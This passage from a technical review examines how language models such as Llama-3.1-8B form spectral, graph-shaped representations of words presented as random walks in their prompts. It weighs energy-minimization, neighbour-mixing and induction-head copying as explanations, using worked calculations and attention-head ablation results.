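For that measurement, they compared the first two principal components with the two smoothest non-constant eigenvectors of the Laplacian. A cosine of 1 would mean a perfect match, and a cosine of 0 would mean no relation.

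| Graph | First component | Second component |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grid | 0.950 | 0.954 |
| Ring | 0.942 | 0.930 |
| Hexagonal lattice | 0.745 | 0.755 |

On the grid and the ring, these two eigenvectors share an eigenvalue, so the cosines depend on which rotation of the pair the researchers used. Even so, values this high mean that the plotted layouts of the grid and the ring are very nearly spectral, while the hexagonal lattice matches less closely. The cosines measure only the shape of the two largest components, not how much of the total variation they contain.

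### The days of the week in the wrong order

Most of the words were barely related, so their existing meanings interfered little with the structure in the prompt. For a harder test, Park and colleagues used the days of the week, which language models already represent in a circle in calendar order. They placed the days on a new ring in shuffled order and prompted the model with pairs of neighbours from it.

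At layer 21, the calendar circle still occupied the first two principal components, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. Plotting only the first two would have made it look as if the prompt had changed nothing.

At first the model predicted days that were neighbours in the calendar. This tendency dropped quickly, then faded slowly as the model began to predict neighbours on the new ring. The old circle was therefore still the largest pattern in the vectors after the model's predictions had shifted to the new ring. Baram and colleagues found a comparable mismatch in people, whose brain signal for an irrelevant graph outlasted the one for the relevant graph.

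The two circles can coexist, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the new ring runs Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday. On this ring, the calendar circle has a Dirichlet energy of 2.45 per unit of squared size, compared with 2.33 for a random pattern that averages to zero and 0.75 for the new ring's own circle. The calendar circle is therefore no smoother on the new graph than a random arrangement. It is also orthogonal to the new circle, so the model can add one without disturbing the other. When Park and colleagues computed the energy separately for different components, they found that it fell in the third and fourth.

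Only part of the representation is spectral here, and this smaller part seems to track the change in behaviour. The largest pattern in the representation comes from training and does not depend on the graph in the prompt.

### Energy falls before accuracy rises

Park and colleagues score predictions by rule-following accuracy, the total probability the model gives to the current word's neighbours in the graph. If apple, car, bird and water form a line and the current word is "car", the score is the probability of "apple" plus the probability of "bird".

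They tracked this score and the Dirichlet energy as the prompt grew. On the grid, the ring and the hexagonal lattice, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the accuracy began to climb steeply. They infer that the model learns the structure first and that the reorganization then allows it to predict well. The order of events fits this account, but it would also fit if reorganization and prediction were separate processes that used the same evidence and reorganization needed less of it.

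The raw energy would also fall if all the vectors merely shrank or drew together. They did not collapse completely, since the words stay apart in the plots and the energy never reached zero. A partial shrinkage is harder to see, and the averaging could cause it. When each word has appeared only once or twice, its average vector is noisy, and the noise pushes all the words apart. As more occurrences enter the average, the noise shrinks and the energy falls, whatever the graph.

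Park and colleagues found similar curves with the standardized energy, which doesn't fall when all the representations shrink together. These curves were noisier, especially for the rings. The agreement matters more than the raw curves because it means neighbours moved closer together relative to the other words.

### A bend in the accuracy curve

Park and colleagues plotted accuracy against the logarithm of the prompt's length and found that it rose slowly at first, then much faster. They fitted two straight lines to the curve and took the point where the lines meet as the transition. This transition appeared on grids, rings and hexagonal lattices of many sizes. They argue that simple copying from the prompt would produce a different curve.

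Larger graphs needed longer prompts. On m × m grids, the transition point grew in proportion to a fixed power of m (a power law). The paper describes m as the number of nodes, but an m × m grid has m² nodes, so the exponent would be half as large if the power law were written in terms of the number of nodes.

To explain the bend, Park and colleagues suggest an analogy with bond percolation, in which links are added at random to unconnected nodes. At first the links create only small clusters, but near a critical number of links, a single cluster suddenly takes in a large share of the nodes. They draw the analogy because, on a graph in separate pieces, any pattern that is constant within each piece has zero energy, so the smoothest patterns show only which piece a node belongs to. The shape of the grid could become visible only once most of the pieces had joined.

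They call the analogy "still loose". Their graphs are small, and small systems blur the sharp transitions that percolation theory describes. They say that testing the theory's scaling laws would require graphs that differ in size by a factor of at least 100. A 40 × 40 grid has 100 times as many nodes as a 4 × 4 grid, but a walk that crossed each of the larger grid's 3,120 links 58 times would be about 180,000 words long.

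The comparison with percolation has a more basic problem. The links a random walk has used are always connected, because each step starts where the last one ended. Random pairs can leave separate pieces, but a ring stays in pieces until at most one link is missing, which takes about 19 pairs on average with ten nodes. Neither case resembles percolation on a grid, where a large cluster forms while many links are still missing. Park and colleagues could reply that the relevant links are those the model has registered, which might be scattered even if the walk is continuous. Testing that would require measuring which links the model has registered at each point in the prompt.

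The bend could appear without a phase transition. For example, 1 − e^(−t/100), where t is the number of words, grows smoothly from 0.01 after one word to 0.10 after ten and 0.63 after a hundred. With t on a logarithmic axis, this looks like a slow phase followed by a fast one, although its growth has no abrupt change. The power law may also arise simply because an m × m grid has 2m(m − 1) links, so any process that has to see each link a few times will need a prompt that grows roughly as m². The data establish that larger graphs take longer, but not that there is a phase transition.

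### Other models and other graphs

The layout also appears in other models. In their appendix, Park and colleagues report similar results for an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B ("8B" means 8 billion parameters, or weights), the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, and the 2B and 9B versions of Google's Gemma-2. In the smallest model, the ring appeared in the second and third components instead of the first two.

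Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, repeated the test with four newer models, Gemma-3 at 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and OLMo-2 at 13 billion. They used grids and lines of 16 and 25 nodes with many random assignments of words, and presented the lines as pairs of neighbours. They divided the Dirichlet energy by the same sum over all pairs of words, linked or not. On a 4 × 4 grid, this ratio is 0.2 on average if the layout is unrelated to the graph and 0.037 if it is a perfect spectral embedding. They also correlated the distances between vectors with the number of links separating their nodes, a test similar to the one Garvert and colleagues applied to their map of the brain data.

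Both measures generally improved as the prompt grew, with some exceptions. On the 16-node line, OLMo-2 formed the layout quickly but lost it much later in the prompt. For Gemma-3 4B on the 5 × 5 grid, the energy was erratic while the correlation rose.

Lepori and colleagues also report the prompt length at which the distance correlation in the late layers was highest. Each cell below gives this length first for a walk at the start of the model's own reply, then for a walk in the user's message. The lengths for lines appear to be measured in pairs instead of single words.

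| Model | 16-node line | 25-node line | 4 × 4 grid | 5 × 5 grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3 4B | 1,300 / 1,600 | 1,500 / 1,550 | 300 / 200 | 100 / 300 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 450 / 300 | 500 / 750 | 850 / 650 | 1,550 / 700 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1,200 / 1,150 | 1,350 / 1,600 | 350 / 400 | 650 / 550 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 150 / 1,400 | 200 / 1,350 | 100 / 250 | 800 / 750 |

The table shows no simple trend with model size. For OLMo-2 on the 16-node line, the best length changes from 150 to 1,400 depending on where the text is placed, even though the layouts were about equally good overall in both placements. Some of these curves are probably nearly flat for long stretches, so small fluctuations determine where the peak falls. Still, the table is evidence against the idea that more context always sharpens the layout.

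In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome (2026) returned to Llama-3.1-8B with a different averaging rule, using the last four occurrences of each word and leaving out words that hadn't yet appeared. The 4 × 4 grid emerged within 900 words, and the plots were more stable than with a fixed window. He then tried several new graph shapes, and the model predicted neighbours and formed a recognisable layout. One layout looked like a three-dimensional shape flattened onto the page, so two components may be too few for some graphs.

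Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, found traces of the graph after much shorter walks, of 48 to 80 steps. They tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, using fruit names arranged on rectangular, triangular and torus grids (a torus grid wraps around at its edges). They trained a linear probe instead of using PCA. The probe is a fixed projection from the model's vectors to a few coordinates in which linked words should be close together. On new walks, it told linked pairs from unlinked ones clearly better than chance.

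On a 4 × 4 grid, a 64-word walk crosses each link fewer than three times on average. The grid appears late in PCA plots partly because PCA shows the graph only when the graph accounts for more variation than anything else. A probe can find the graph earlier because it is trained to look for it.

### One map or many?

Ransome also tested whether Llama-3.1-8B always lays out the grid in the same plane. He took the plane of the first two components from each of ten runs and measured how far apart the planes were. They were very similar when the same words were in the same positions, and almost unrelated when both the words and the positions were new. He had expected the plane to stay the same when he kept the words and shuffled only their positions, but it didn't. The model evidently builds each layout from directions that depend on the particular words and on which words are neighbours, rather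 than reusing one plane for every grid.

This result is still compatible with the success of a fixed probe if linked words come to share some of their content. Almost any projection that spreads the fruit words apart would then place linked ones slightly closer together than unlinked ones. A probe could detect this even if no direction in the model means "left" or "up" in every walk.

A model can also form two layouts at once. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts that switched every 100 words between walks on a 4 × 4 grid and walks on a 16-node ring. In one version, both graphs used the same 16 words. After 1,400 words, divided equally between the graphs, the grid was visible in one plane of principal components and the ring in another. The separation is informative because each plane shows one recognisable graph instead of a blend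 of the two. The researchers also emphasise that the planes are orthogonal, but principal components are orthogonal by construction. The days of the week gave a similar result, although one of those two layouts came from training.

### How much of the variation belongs to the graph?

Kowalyshyn and colleagues' data also show that a plot can differ from the overall numbers. The plane of the first two components showed only part of the ring after 200 words, but the whole ring was clear after 1,400. Normalized energy should have fallen between those points, but it rose slightly, from 0.785 to 0.828. They write that the geometry and the behaviour "move together", but this measure doesn't support that claim.

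The normalization divides the score by the size of the vectors, weighted by the degrees of the nodes. On a 16-node ring, a layout unrelated to the graph would score 1.07 on average, and the smoothest circle would score 0.08. A score of 0.828 is much closer to that of the unrelated layout. If the rest of the variation were spread evenly over the other patterns, the circle would account for only about a third of the total.

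The vectors can therefore contain a good circle even if most of their variation lies elsewhere. If a spectral representation must have most of its variation in the smooth patterns, this one isn't spectral, even though its two largest components are. The cosines near 0.95 that Park and colleagues report are compatible with this. It would help if future studies reported, next to each plot, the share of total variation along each Laplacian eigenvector. Researchers have all the model's vectors, so this takes only a few lines of code, whereas the same measurement in the human brain would require recordings from a great many neurons.

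### A graph the model never sees directly

In all of these experiments, each word stands for one node, so the links are between words. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) describes a harder version, in which the walk takes place on a hidden 4 × 4 grid and each node emits one of four words at random. Two linked nodes can then produce 16 word pairs in each direction, which makes 768 ordered pairs for the whole grid. Each pair appears fewer than three times on average in a prompt of 2,048 words.

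The experimenters held back some of these pairs and then inserted them in test sequences. The model predicted them successfully, although the two words in each pair had never appeared together in the prompt. It must therefore have used some similarity between words that come from the same node or have the same surroundings. For geometry, the study measured "straightening", a decrease in how sharply the model's vectors change direction from one word to the next, rather than whether the vectors form a map of the grid. The result is good evidence that the model picks up structure beyond individual word pairs, but it doesn't show that the structure is a spectral layout.

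### Larger models

All the measurements of the layout come from open models of small or moderate size. The largest is Gemma-3 27B, and most of the detailed work uses Llama-3.1-8B. Matsutani et al. and Kowalyshyn et al. both name larger models as a next step.

Lepori and colleagues tested larger commercial systems, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, only through their answers, because the companies don't give access to the internal vectors. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, two Gemini models often recognised a 4 × 4 or 5 × 5 grid. An answer counted as correct if it mentioned the right kind of grid, even if it put every word in the wrong place. These models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they could list the links in text and work out the shape from the list. A correct description is therefore weak evidence about the geometry of their vectors.

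## Why does the model's layout come out spectral?

Nobody trained Llama-3.1-8B to draw graphs, but its plotted layouts of the grid and the ring are close to the spectral embedding. Researchers have proposed three explanations. Park and colleagues suggest that the model lowers the Dirichlet energy of its word vectors. Arditi traces the layout to attention heads that blend each word with the word before it. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) proves that repeated blending removes all but the smoothest patterns, under certain assumptions about attention. These explanations overlap, and small examples show that such a layout requires little computation.

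### A theorem about minimum energy

Park and colleagues hypothesize that the energy of the word vectors falls as the prompt grows because the model internally performs a kind of optimization. Their theorem describes where such a process would end. Identical vectors have zero energy, so the theorem also requires the vectors to stay spread out.

It states this requirement in terms of singular values. We can write any set of word vectors as a sum of patterns over the nodes. The patterns are at right angles to one another, and each runs along its own direction in the vector space. A pattern's singular value is its size. To get the total energy, we multiply each pattern's energy at unit size by its singular value squared, then add the results.

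The theorem sets a minimum for the largest size, a lower minimum for the second largest, and so on. Raising a size above its minimum only adds energy, so the lowest-energy layout has every size at its minimum. That layout also pairs the largest size with the smoothest pattern, the second largest with the second smoothest, and so on.

Suppose the minimums on the six-node ring are 3, 2 and 1. The constant pattern takes size 3 at no cost. The cosine and the sine take the other two, for an energy of 4 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 5. Replacing the sine with the alternating pattern would raise the total to 4 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 8. PCA subtracts the average, which removes the constant pattern, and the remaining two components are the spectral embedding. (The theorem as printed promises one component for each minimum, but the constant pattern uses one of them up.)

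The theorem depends heavily on the minimums, which keep the words apart, but it doesn't explain where they would come from in a language model. It also applies only once the energy is fully minimized and no variation remains beyond the required patterns. A model whose energy has only fallen somewhat could still have almost any layout.

Park and colleagues offer as evidence the high cosines between the model's components and the Laplacian eigenvectors. These cosines are consistent with the theorem, but also with any other process that leaves the smooth patterns largest. A clear picture also does not require falling energy, since in the data of Kowalyshyn and colleagues the ring became easier to see while the normalized energy rose slightly.

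### One round of neighbour mixing

A previous-token head is an attention head that copies information from the preceding position into the current one. In a random walk, the preceding word is always a neighbour of the current word. Over many occurrences, each neighbour precedes the word about equally often, so the word's average vector should contain the word itself plus the mean of its neighbours.

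Arditi tested whether this alone could produce a grid by giving each of the 16 nodes a random vector of 4,096 numbers, the width of Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream, and then adding to each vector the mean of its neighbours' original vectors. PCA showed a shapeless cloud before this one addition and a clear 4 × 4 grid after it.

Taking the mean over neighbours on the six-node ring means multiplying by P, so the whole step multiplies by I + P. This keeps the shape of each eigenvector of P and scales it by 1 plus its eigenvalue: 2 for the constant pattern, 1.5 for the cosine and the sine, 0.5 for the two-cycle patterns and 0 for the alternating one. Random vectors in so many dimensions have almost the same variance along every pattern, so the plane PCA finds at the start is almost arbitrary. Because variance grows with the square of size, after one round the cosine and sine patterns, which form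 the circle, have nine times the variance of the two-cycle patterns and 90% of the variance that remains after PCA subtracts the mean.

The table gives the variance along each pattern, relative to the original random vectors, for this rule and two others:

| Pattern on the ring | Word plus neighbours' mean | Neighbours' mean only | Neighbours' mean added in separate directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
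| One cycle (two patterns) | 2.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Two cycles (two patterns) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Alternating | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The second rule replaces each word's vector with the mean of its neighbours' vectors and discards the original. The alternating pattern then keeps its full strength while all the others shrink, so the first component separates odd nodes from even ones. The same happens on any graph whose nodes we can colour black and white so that every link joins different colours, including square grids and hexagonal lattices. Keeping the original vector is therefore essential, and the model does this because each layer adds its output to the existing vector.

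The effect is weaker on the 4 × 4 grid. One round of mixing puts 37% of the variance in the first two components, compared with 13% for random vectors. Each of these two components has only 1.4 times the variance of the third. The grid still appears because chance differences between the original random vectors are much smaller.

In the ring prompts, only the second word of each random pair follows a neighbour. The first word picks up, on average, the mean of all the words, which PCA removes. The mixing is half as strong as a result, so each pattern's size is multiplied by 1 plus half its eigenvalue. On the ten-node ring, the circle would still fill the first two principal components, which together would account for 44% of the variation.

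The same arithmetic can account for the days-of-the-week result. In the example order used earlier, one round of half-strength mixing multiplies the variance of the new circle by 1.72 and that of the calendar circle by 0.79, so the new circle's variance grows by a factor of about 2.2 relative to the calendar circle's. If the calendar circle's variance starts out more than 2.2 times as large, the calendar circle stays in the first two components and the new circle appears in the next two, as happened in the model.

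Neighbour mixing also explains why Ransome found the layout in a different plane after moving the same words to new positions. Each axis of the plane is a weighted sum of word vectors, and the weights depend on where each word sits in the graph. Ransome also links this result to Arditi's account.

### What the copy has to look like

Arditi's toy model adds the neighbour's vector unchanged. A real attention head first multiplies the vector by learned low-rank matrices, which discard most of its directions and can rotate the rest. Arditi lists this difference among the limitations.

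The last column of the table shows the extreme case, in which the copied material keeps its full size but points in directions unrelated to the original words. The word and its neighbours then no longer reinforce or cancel each other, and the alternating pattern becomes the largest. Smooth patterns are largest only if the copy of "apple" inside the vector for "bird" partly resembles the vector for "apple".

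Arditi has some evidence that the model mixes the current and previous words' vectors in shared directions. Arditi plotted each of the last 200 vectors in a 1,400-word walk on the plane computed from the averaged vectors. The points clustered by both the current word and the one before it. When "math" followed "plane", for example, the points tended to lie between the two words' centres, as expected from such mixing. A direct test would multiply a typical word vector by each previous-token head's matrices and measure how much of the result points in the original vector's direction.

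### Convergence over context, then over layers

A language model has many layers, so mixing can happen more than once. A second round on the ring multiplies each pattern by its factor again, and the circle's variance grows from 9 times that of the two-cycle patterns to 81 times. Yang and colleagues base a theory on this repetition and call it "double convergence".

Convergence over context means that, within one layer, the vectors for different occurrences of a word approach a single vector as the prompt gets longer. This limit depends only on the word, and the distance from it shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the square root of the position in the prompt. Convergence over layers describes how these limiting vectors change as they pass through the network.

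The researchers don't derive the attention patterns from the model's weights. They assume that each layer's attention is a weighted combination of four types:

- attention to earlier occurrences of the same word;
- attention to occurrences of its neighbours;
- attention to all words in proportion to their frequency;
- attention to the first position in the prompt, which often receives a large share of attention whatever it contains (an "attention sink").

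The last two types add the same vector to every word, so they don't affect the layout. Only the first two matter, and with weights a and b they change the vector z of word x to

a·z(x) + b·(weighted mean of z over the neighbours of x).

This is Arditi's rule with adjustable weights. The theorem also allows for the feed-forward parts of each layer, which process each position separately, as long as they don't amplify jagged patterns enough to undo the effect of attention. The jagged patterns vanish relative to the smooth ones in the limit of an infinitely long prompt, followed by the limit of infinitely many layers.

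The theorem as stated ranks patterns by the absolute values of their eigenvalues under neighbour averaging. On a square grid, the alternating pattern has eigenvalue −1 and would rank near the top. The self-attention term, a, prevents this if it is large enough. On the six-node ring, a has to be more than a quarter of b for the circle to rank above the alternating pattern. The main theorem leaves out the residual connection, which carries each vector forward to the next layer, but an appendix shows that including it adds 1 to a. This always meets the condition, but it slows convergence because each layer changes the vectors proportionally less.

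Yang and colleagues checked the assumption about attention by measuring the attention weights in Llama-3.1-8B. More than 72% of the total went to the same word, its neighbours or the first position. They did not count attention to all words as a category because it would cover everything. The check is weak because, on a 4 × 4 grid, a head that spread its attention evenly over a long walk would already put 28% on the current word and its neighbours, and attention to the first position gives no information about the graph.

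Previous-token heads also don't fit the theory. It requires a head to divide its attention among a word's neighbours in proportion to how often they appear in the whole prompt, but a previous-token head attends to only one neighbour each time. With such a head, the average of a word's vectors settles on a single point, but the vectors themselves never do, however long the prompt. Arditi's clusters seem closer to this pattern, since they still separated by preceding word near the end of a 1,400-word prompt. Both accounts include the smoothing but attribute it to different behaviour in the heads.

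### The squeezed edge of the grid

Park and colleagues attribute the stretched centre of the model's grid to visit frequency, and Yang and colleagues give a more specific reason. In their theory, each neighbour of a word is weighted by how often the walk visits it, so the attention layers act on a reweighted graph where each link's weight is the product of its two nodes' visit frequencies. On a 4 × 4 grid, a link between two central words has 16/6, or about 2.7, times the weight of a link at a corner. In Yang and colleagues' plots, the leading eigenvectors of this graph's normalized matrix M look similar to the model's layout after about 2,400 words.

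However, their theorem applies to the word vectors after multiplying each one by the square root of its node's weighted degree. To get the layout itself, we have to divide M's eigenvectors by that factor. This changes the answer considerably. The table gives the width of the middle gap divided by the width of an outer gap, along one of the two middle rows:

| Source of the layout | Middle gap ÷ outer gap |
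| --- | --- |
| Laplacian L | 1.41 |
| Transition matrix P | 1.63 |
| One round of Arditi's mixing | 2.05 |
| Eigenvectors of M | 2.81 |
| Eigenvectors of M, divided as the theorem requires | 1.36 |

The visit frequencies alone make the grid slightly more even than P does. Most of the squeeze in the plotted prediction comes from the degree factor that the theorem removes. All five rules produce some squeeze, so its presence doesn't favour any of them. Measuring the ratio in the model's own layout at several layers would narrow the choice between the rules.

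### Noise, and whether energy is a cause

Yang and colleagues also predicted that if the model suppresses jagged patterns, it should tolerate errors in the prompt. They generated walks that jumped to a random word with 1% probability at each step, and they counted the steps between unlinked words in a moving window of 500. The prompt's expected error rate stayed at about four per window on a 4 × 4 grid, but errors in the model's output gradually disappeared as the prompt grew.

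This is a useful finding about the model's behaviour, but it isn't specific evidence for the theory. A program that counted which word followed which and always chose the most common would also stop making errors, because a true link soon occurs more often than any one false link. The noise isn't specifically jagged either, because on a graph with equal degrees, random jumps reduce the eigenvalue of every non-constant pattern by the same 1% on average and leave the eigenvectors unchanged.

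Their other argument is that energy minimization can't be the basic explanation, because it doesn't explain why a model would reduce energy, or why the energy stays above zero when solutions with zero energy are easy to find. Park and colleagues' theorem allows for positive energy by setting minimum sizes, but it assumes those minimums without explaining them.

Yang and colleagues rescaled the vectors to the same overall size at each layer and separated their energy into components. Total energy fell from layer to layer while the energy in the smoothest components rose. Variation had moved from jagged patterns to smooth ones, which lowered the total. A process that reduced all differences between neighbours would have lowered both the total and the energy in the smoothest components.

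The same thing happens in the smaller ring example, where one round of neighbour mixing cuts the average energy of random vectors from 2.4 to 1.2 per unit of squared size, even though the mixing rule never calculates the energy.

Even so, "the model minimizes energy" and "its heads mix neighbours" can describe the same computation. On the ring, I + P equals 2(I − L/4). Subtracting a multiple of Lx from x is a step of gradient descent on the Dirichlet energy, meaning a small move in the direction that reduces the energy fastest. So a round of mixing is one such step, followed by a doubling of all the vectors. The mixing account is more useful because it identifies parts of the model that an experimenter can switch off.

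### What mixing leaves unexplained

The timing is the clearest problem. Previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, yet the grid becomes clear only after many words, as Arditi acknowledges. A shortage of data can't fully explain the delay, because Park and colleagues' 50-word window contains about 33 occurrences of each corner word across all 16 prompts. If copying from the preceding position were enough, the grid should be visible within the first 50 words.

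Arditi suggests that the theory of Yang and colleagues may give a fuller account because it includes prompt length. The theory predicts that the layout will sharpen only gradually with context. Its upper limit on the remaining error shrinks by a factor of four between the 100th word and the 1,600th, but it doesn't give the constants needed to predict when a grid should appear.

The delay might come from the attention weights, which the theory treats as fixed for each layer. A head can't attend to the neighbours of "apple" until the prompt has shown which words they are. If attention to neighbours grows as the links become known, the layout would appear late. Measuring the share of attention that goes to neighbours at each point in the prompt would test this. It wouldn't explain how training produced heads that behave this way, a question Yang and colleagues name as the next step.

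The theorem also describes the limit of infinite depth, and in practice the model is far from that limit. Yang and colleagues explain the loss of the words' original meanings as the removal of jagged patterns. But the calendar circle, which is about as jagged on the shuffled ring as a random pattern, still dominated at layer 21 of 32.

Mixing may also explain other findings that seem to require more, such as the separate planes in which the model represented Kowalyshyn and colleagues' interleaved grid and ring. They argue that a circuit that accumulates local transitions would instead blend the two graphs into a single representation. But suppose mixing acts on an equal blend of the two transition matrices, and a word's position on one graph is unrelated to its position on the other. Patterns that are smooth on one graph are then close to random on the other. The ring's circle has an eigenvalue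 of about 0.46 in the blend, and the grid's two main patterns have about 0.39, so both sets of patterns would be among the largest components, roughly at right angles to each other. The separation would be imperfect because the ring's two-cycle patterns follow at 0.35, so the cleanness of the model's planes might still be evidence against simple mixing. Running Arditi's toy model on the same blend would show how strong that evidence is.

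The hidden grid in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* is a similar case. The model predicted pairs of words it had never seen together, which it could not have done by recalling exact pairs. Mixing followed by recall might explain this. Each node can emit four words, and mixing makes them more alike by adding nearly the same average surroundings to each. A later layer could then predict what had followed similar words.

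### Waves from any smooth data

The spectral layout may also have a simpler explanation that concerns PCA more than language models. Statisticians have long known that PCA and related methods produce arches and waves when data vary smoothly along a line. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) analysed the arches in *Horseshoes in Multidimensional Scaling and Local Kernel Methods*, and Shinn (2023) described the waves in *Phantom Oscillations in Principal Component Analysis*.

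On a ring, the layout comes out spectral because of symmetry. If the similarity between two nodes depends only on the number of steps between them, the similarity table has the same cosines and sines as eigenvectors, whatever the exact values. If similarity also falls off smoothly with distance, the cosine and sine that complete one cycle around the ring usually come first, and PCA draws a circle. On a line of six nodes, the smoothest non-constant pattern runs from one end to the other, and the next has the values 0.87, 0, −0.87, −0.87, 0 and 0.87. Plotting one against the other produces an arch, even though the graph has no bend.

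Despite this artefact, the model's layout does reflect the hidden graph. The experimenters assigned words to nodes at random, so PCA could draw the graph only if the vectors had taken in information about it. Random vectors without mixing produce no grid. But the artefact undermines the inference from a wave-like component to a model that computes waves. The circle shows that neighbouring nodes have more similar vectors than distant ones, and PCA produces the wave-like components from that similarity.

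Slow drift in a model's vectors over a prompt can also create false smoothness. Words that appear close together in the prompt will then have similar vectors, and a random walk visits graph neighbours close together. Averaging over prompts with different starting points reduces this effect. The ring prompts largely avoid it because each pair is independent of the one before. An analysis of a single walk needs a control, such as removing the average trend over positions before running PCA, much as Garvert and colleagues controlled for the delay between pictures.

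A shared geometry is therefore weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because a brain that estimates future visits, a network that mixes each word with the one before it, and an algorithm that minimizes energy can all produce the same geometry.

Comparing how much of the variation each pattern holds is more informative. The circle holds 90% after one round of mixing, 86% under exp(A), and 63% under the successor representation with g = 0.8. But more rounds of mixing or a different discount would change these figures, so a match between a brain and a model would still need support from an experiment that changes the mechanism.

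For example, one could insert the same filler word after every word of the walk. A head that copies only from the preceding position would then add the same vector to every word, and PCA would remove it. If the grid disappeared, this copying would be the likely source of the original grid. If the grid survived, the model must be gathering information about neighbours in some other way, perhaps with heads that look two positions back.

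## Does the model need the layout to predict the next word?

Park and colleagues believe that the reorganized layout allows the model to predict well. Arditi proposes instead that the model remembers which word followed which, and that the layout is a by-product. To decide between these accounts, researchers have switched off parts of the model, erased directions from its vectors, and moved vectors from one run to another.

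### Recalling word pairs

Arditi's explanation relies on a circuit that Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied in language models generally. An induction circuit combines two kinds of attention head, and on a graph walk it works as follows:

1. The prompt contains "apple bird". At "bird", a previous-token head copies information about "apple" into the vector. The vector now has a tag that amounts to "preceded by apple".
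2. Later, the walk returns to "apple". An induction head compares the current word with the tags at earlier positions and attends to the positions where the tag matches, including that "bird".
3. The head copies the word it finds there into the current vector, which makes "bird" a more likely prediction.

After the walk has visited "apple" many times, some of the matching positions hold "bird" and others hold "house", so the head divides its attention between them and both words become likely. Each recalled word is a valid neighbour because the walk has already stepped to it from "apple". The circuit doesn't need information about the overall shape of the graph.

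High rule-following accuracy is weak evidence that a model knows the graph, because this kind of recall can also produce it. On a random walk, the word before the current one is always a neighbour, so a program that always predicted a step back would score a perfect 1. Llama-3.1-8B evidently doesn't use this strategy much, since its accuracy starts low and climbs over hundreds of words.

### Perfect and imperfect copying

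Park and colleagues considered copying and rejected it. Their simplest baseline is right whenever the current word has already appeared in the prompt. If the prompt consisted of l independent random draws from n words, the probability of this would be

p₁ = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l.

A second baseline needs two appearances, so it subtracts the probability of exactly one:

p₂ = p₁ − l · (1/n) · ((n − 1)/n)^(l − 1).

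On a 50-node ring and a 5 × 5 grid, neither curve matched the model's accuracy, which rose slowly and then more steeply.

Both baselines assume a copier that never fails once it has seen enough examples. A real attention head has to divide its attention among all earlier positions, and the first position often takes a large share. Suppose an induction head gives each matching position a weight of 300, the first position 2,000 and every other position 1. If we treat the share of attention on matching positions as the accuracy, the three copiers compare like this on a 5 × 5 grid:

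| Words in the prompt | One appearance | Two appearances | Imperfect copier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 30 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The weights are invented, but the reason for the delay is general. A single match has little weight compared with the first position, but 20 matches together have substantial weight. On a logarithmic axis, the imperfect copier's accuracy rises slowly and then faster, as the model's does. The copier also takes longer to improve on larger graphs, where each word appears less often: after 1,000 words, its accuracy is 0.86 on a 4 × 4 grid and 0.50 on a 10 × 10 grid. So Park and colleagues have ruled out perfect copying after one or two examples, but not imperfect copying that pools many examples.

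In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the task on small grids with models of up to 3 billion parameters. They used similar baselines, which give the fraction of positions where the current word has already been the start of a step once or twice. They interpret these baselines more cautiously, as showing when copying becomes possible, not as upper bounds on what a model can learn.

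*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* directly tests for copying. The researchers gave Gemma-2-27B a walk on a 6 × 6 grid, followed by a second walk of five words. In one condition, the same five-word sequence had already appeared once near the start of the prompt. This repetition changed the neighbours' logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities) by only 0.1 standard deviations, and the researchers inferred that the model doesn't rely solely on copying.

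The test counts against copying long stretches of text, but it provides little evidence about whether the model pools word pairs. The grid has 60 links, or 120 possible steps counting direction, so a 1,024-word walk takes each step eight or nine times on average. The repetition adds one more example of just four steps, so a circuit that pools word pairs would barely respond to it.

Their hidden-grid experiment is a stronger challenge because exact recall can't predict unseen pairs. However, the four words at each hidden node came from one category, such as animals or food. An induction head that matches similar words as well as identical ones could therefore retrieve what had followed another animal, even without mixing.

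A cleaner test would use a walk that crosses one link in only one direction. A model that used an undirected map would predict the reverse step, while a circuit that looks up which words followed the current one earlier in the walk would give that step no extra probability.

### Switching off attention heads

Arditi tested the copying account by setting the output of selected heads to zero. To find the heads, he gave the model a random sequence of 32 tokens twice in a row. A previous-token head attends one position back throughout. In the second half, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's first appearance. Arditi ranked all 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B on each behaviour and removed up to 32 from the top of each list. The accuracies below are approximate values for the 4 × 4 grid, averaged over 16 walks:

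| Heads removed | Accuracy | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.90 | The grid is visible |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 | Little change in accuracy |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 | Accuracy still rises with context |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 | Accuracy still rises, and the grid remains |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | Below 0.60 | Accuracy levels off |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 | Accuracy levels off, and the grid is disrupted |

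The layout is not enough for good predictions, since removing 32 induction heads cut accuracy by more than half while the grid remained. Lepori and colleagues also found that models can form a layout and still predict badly when they have to use it after a delay.

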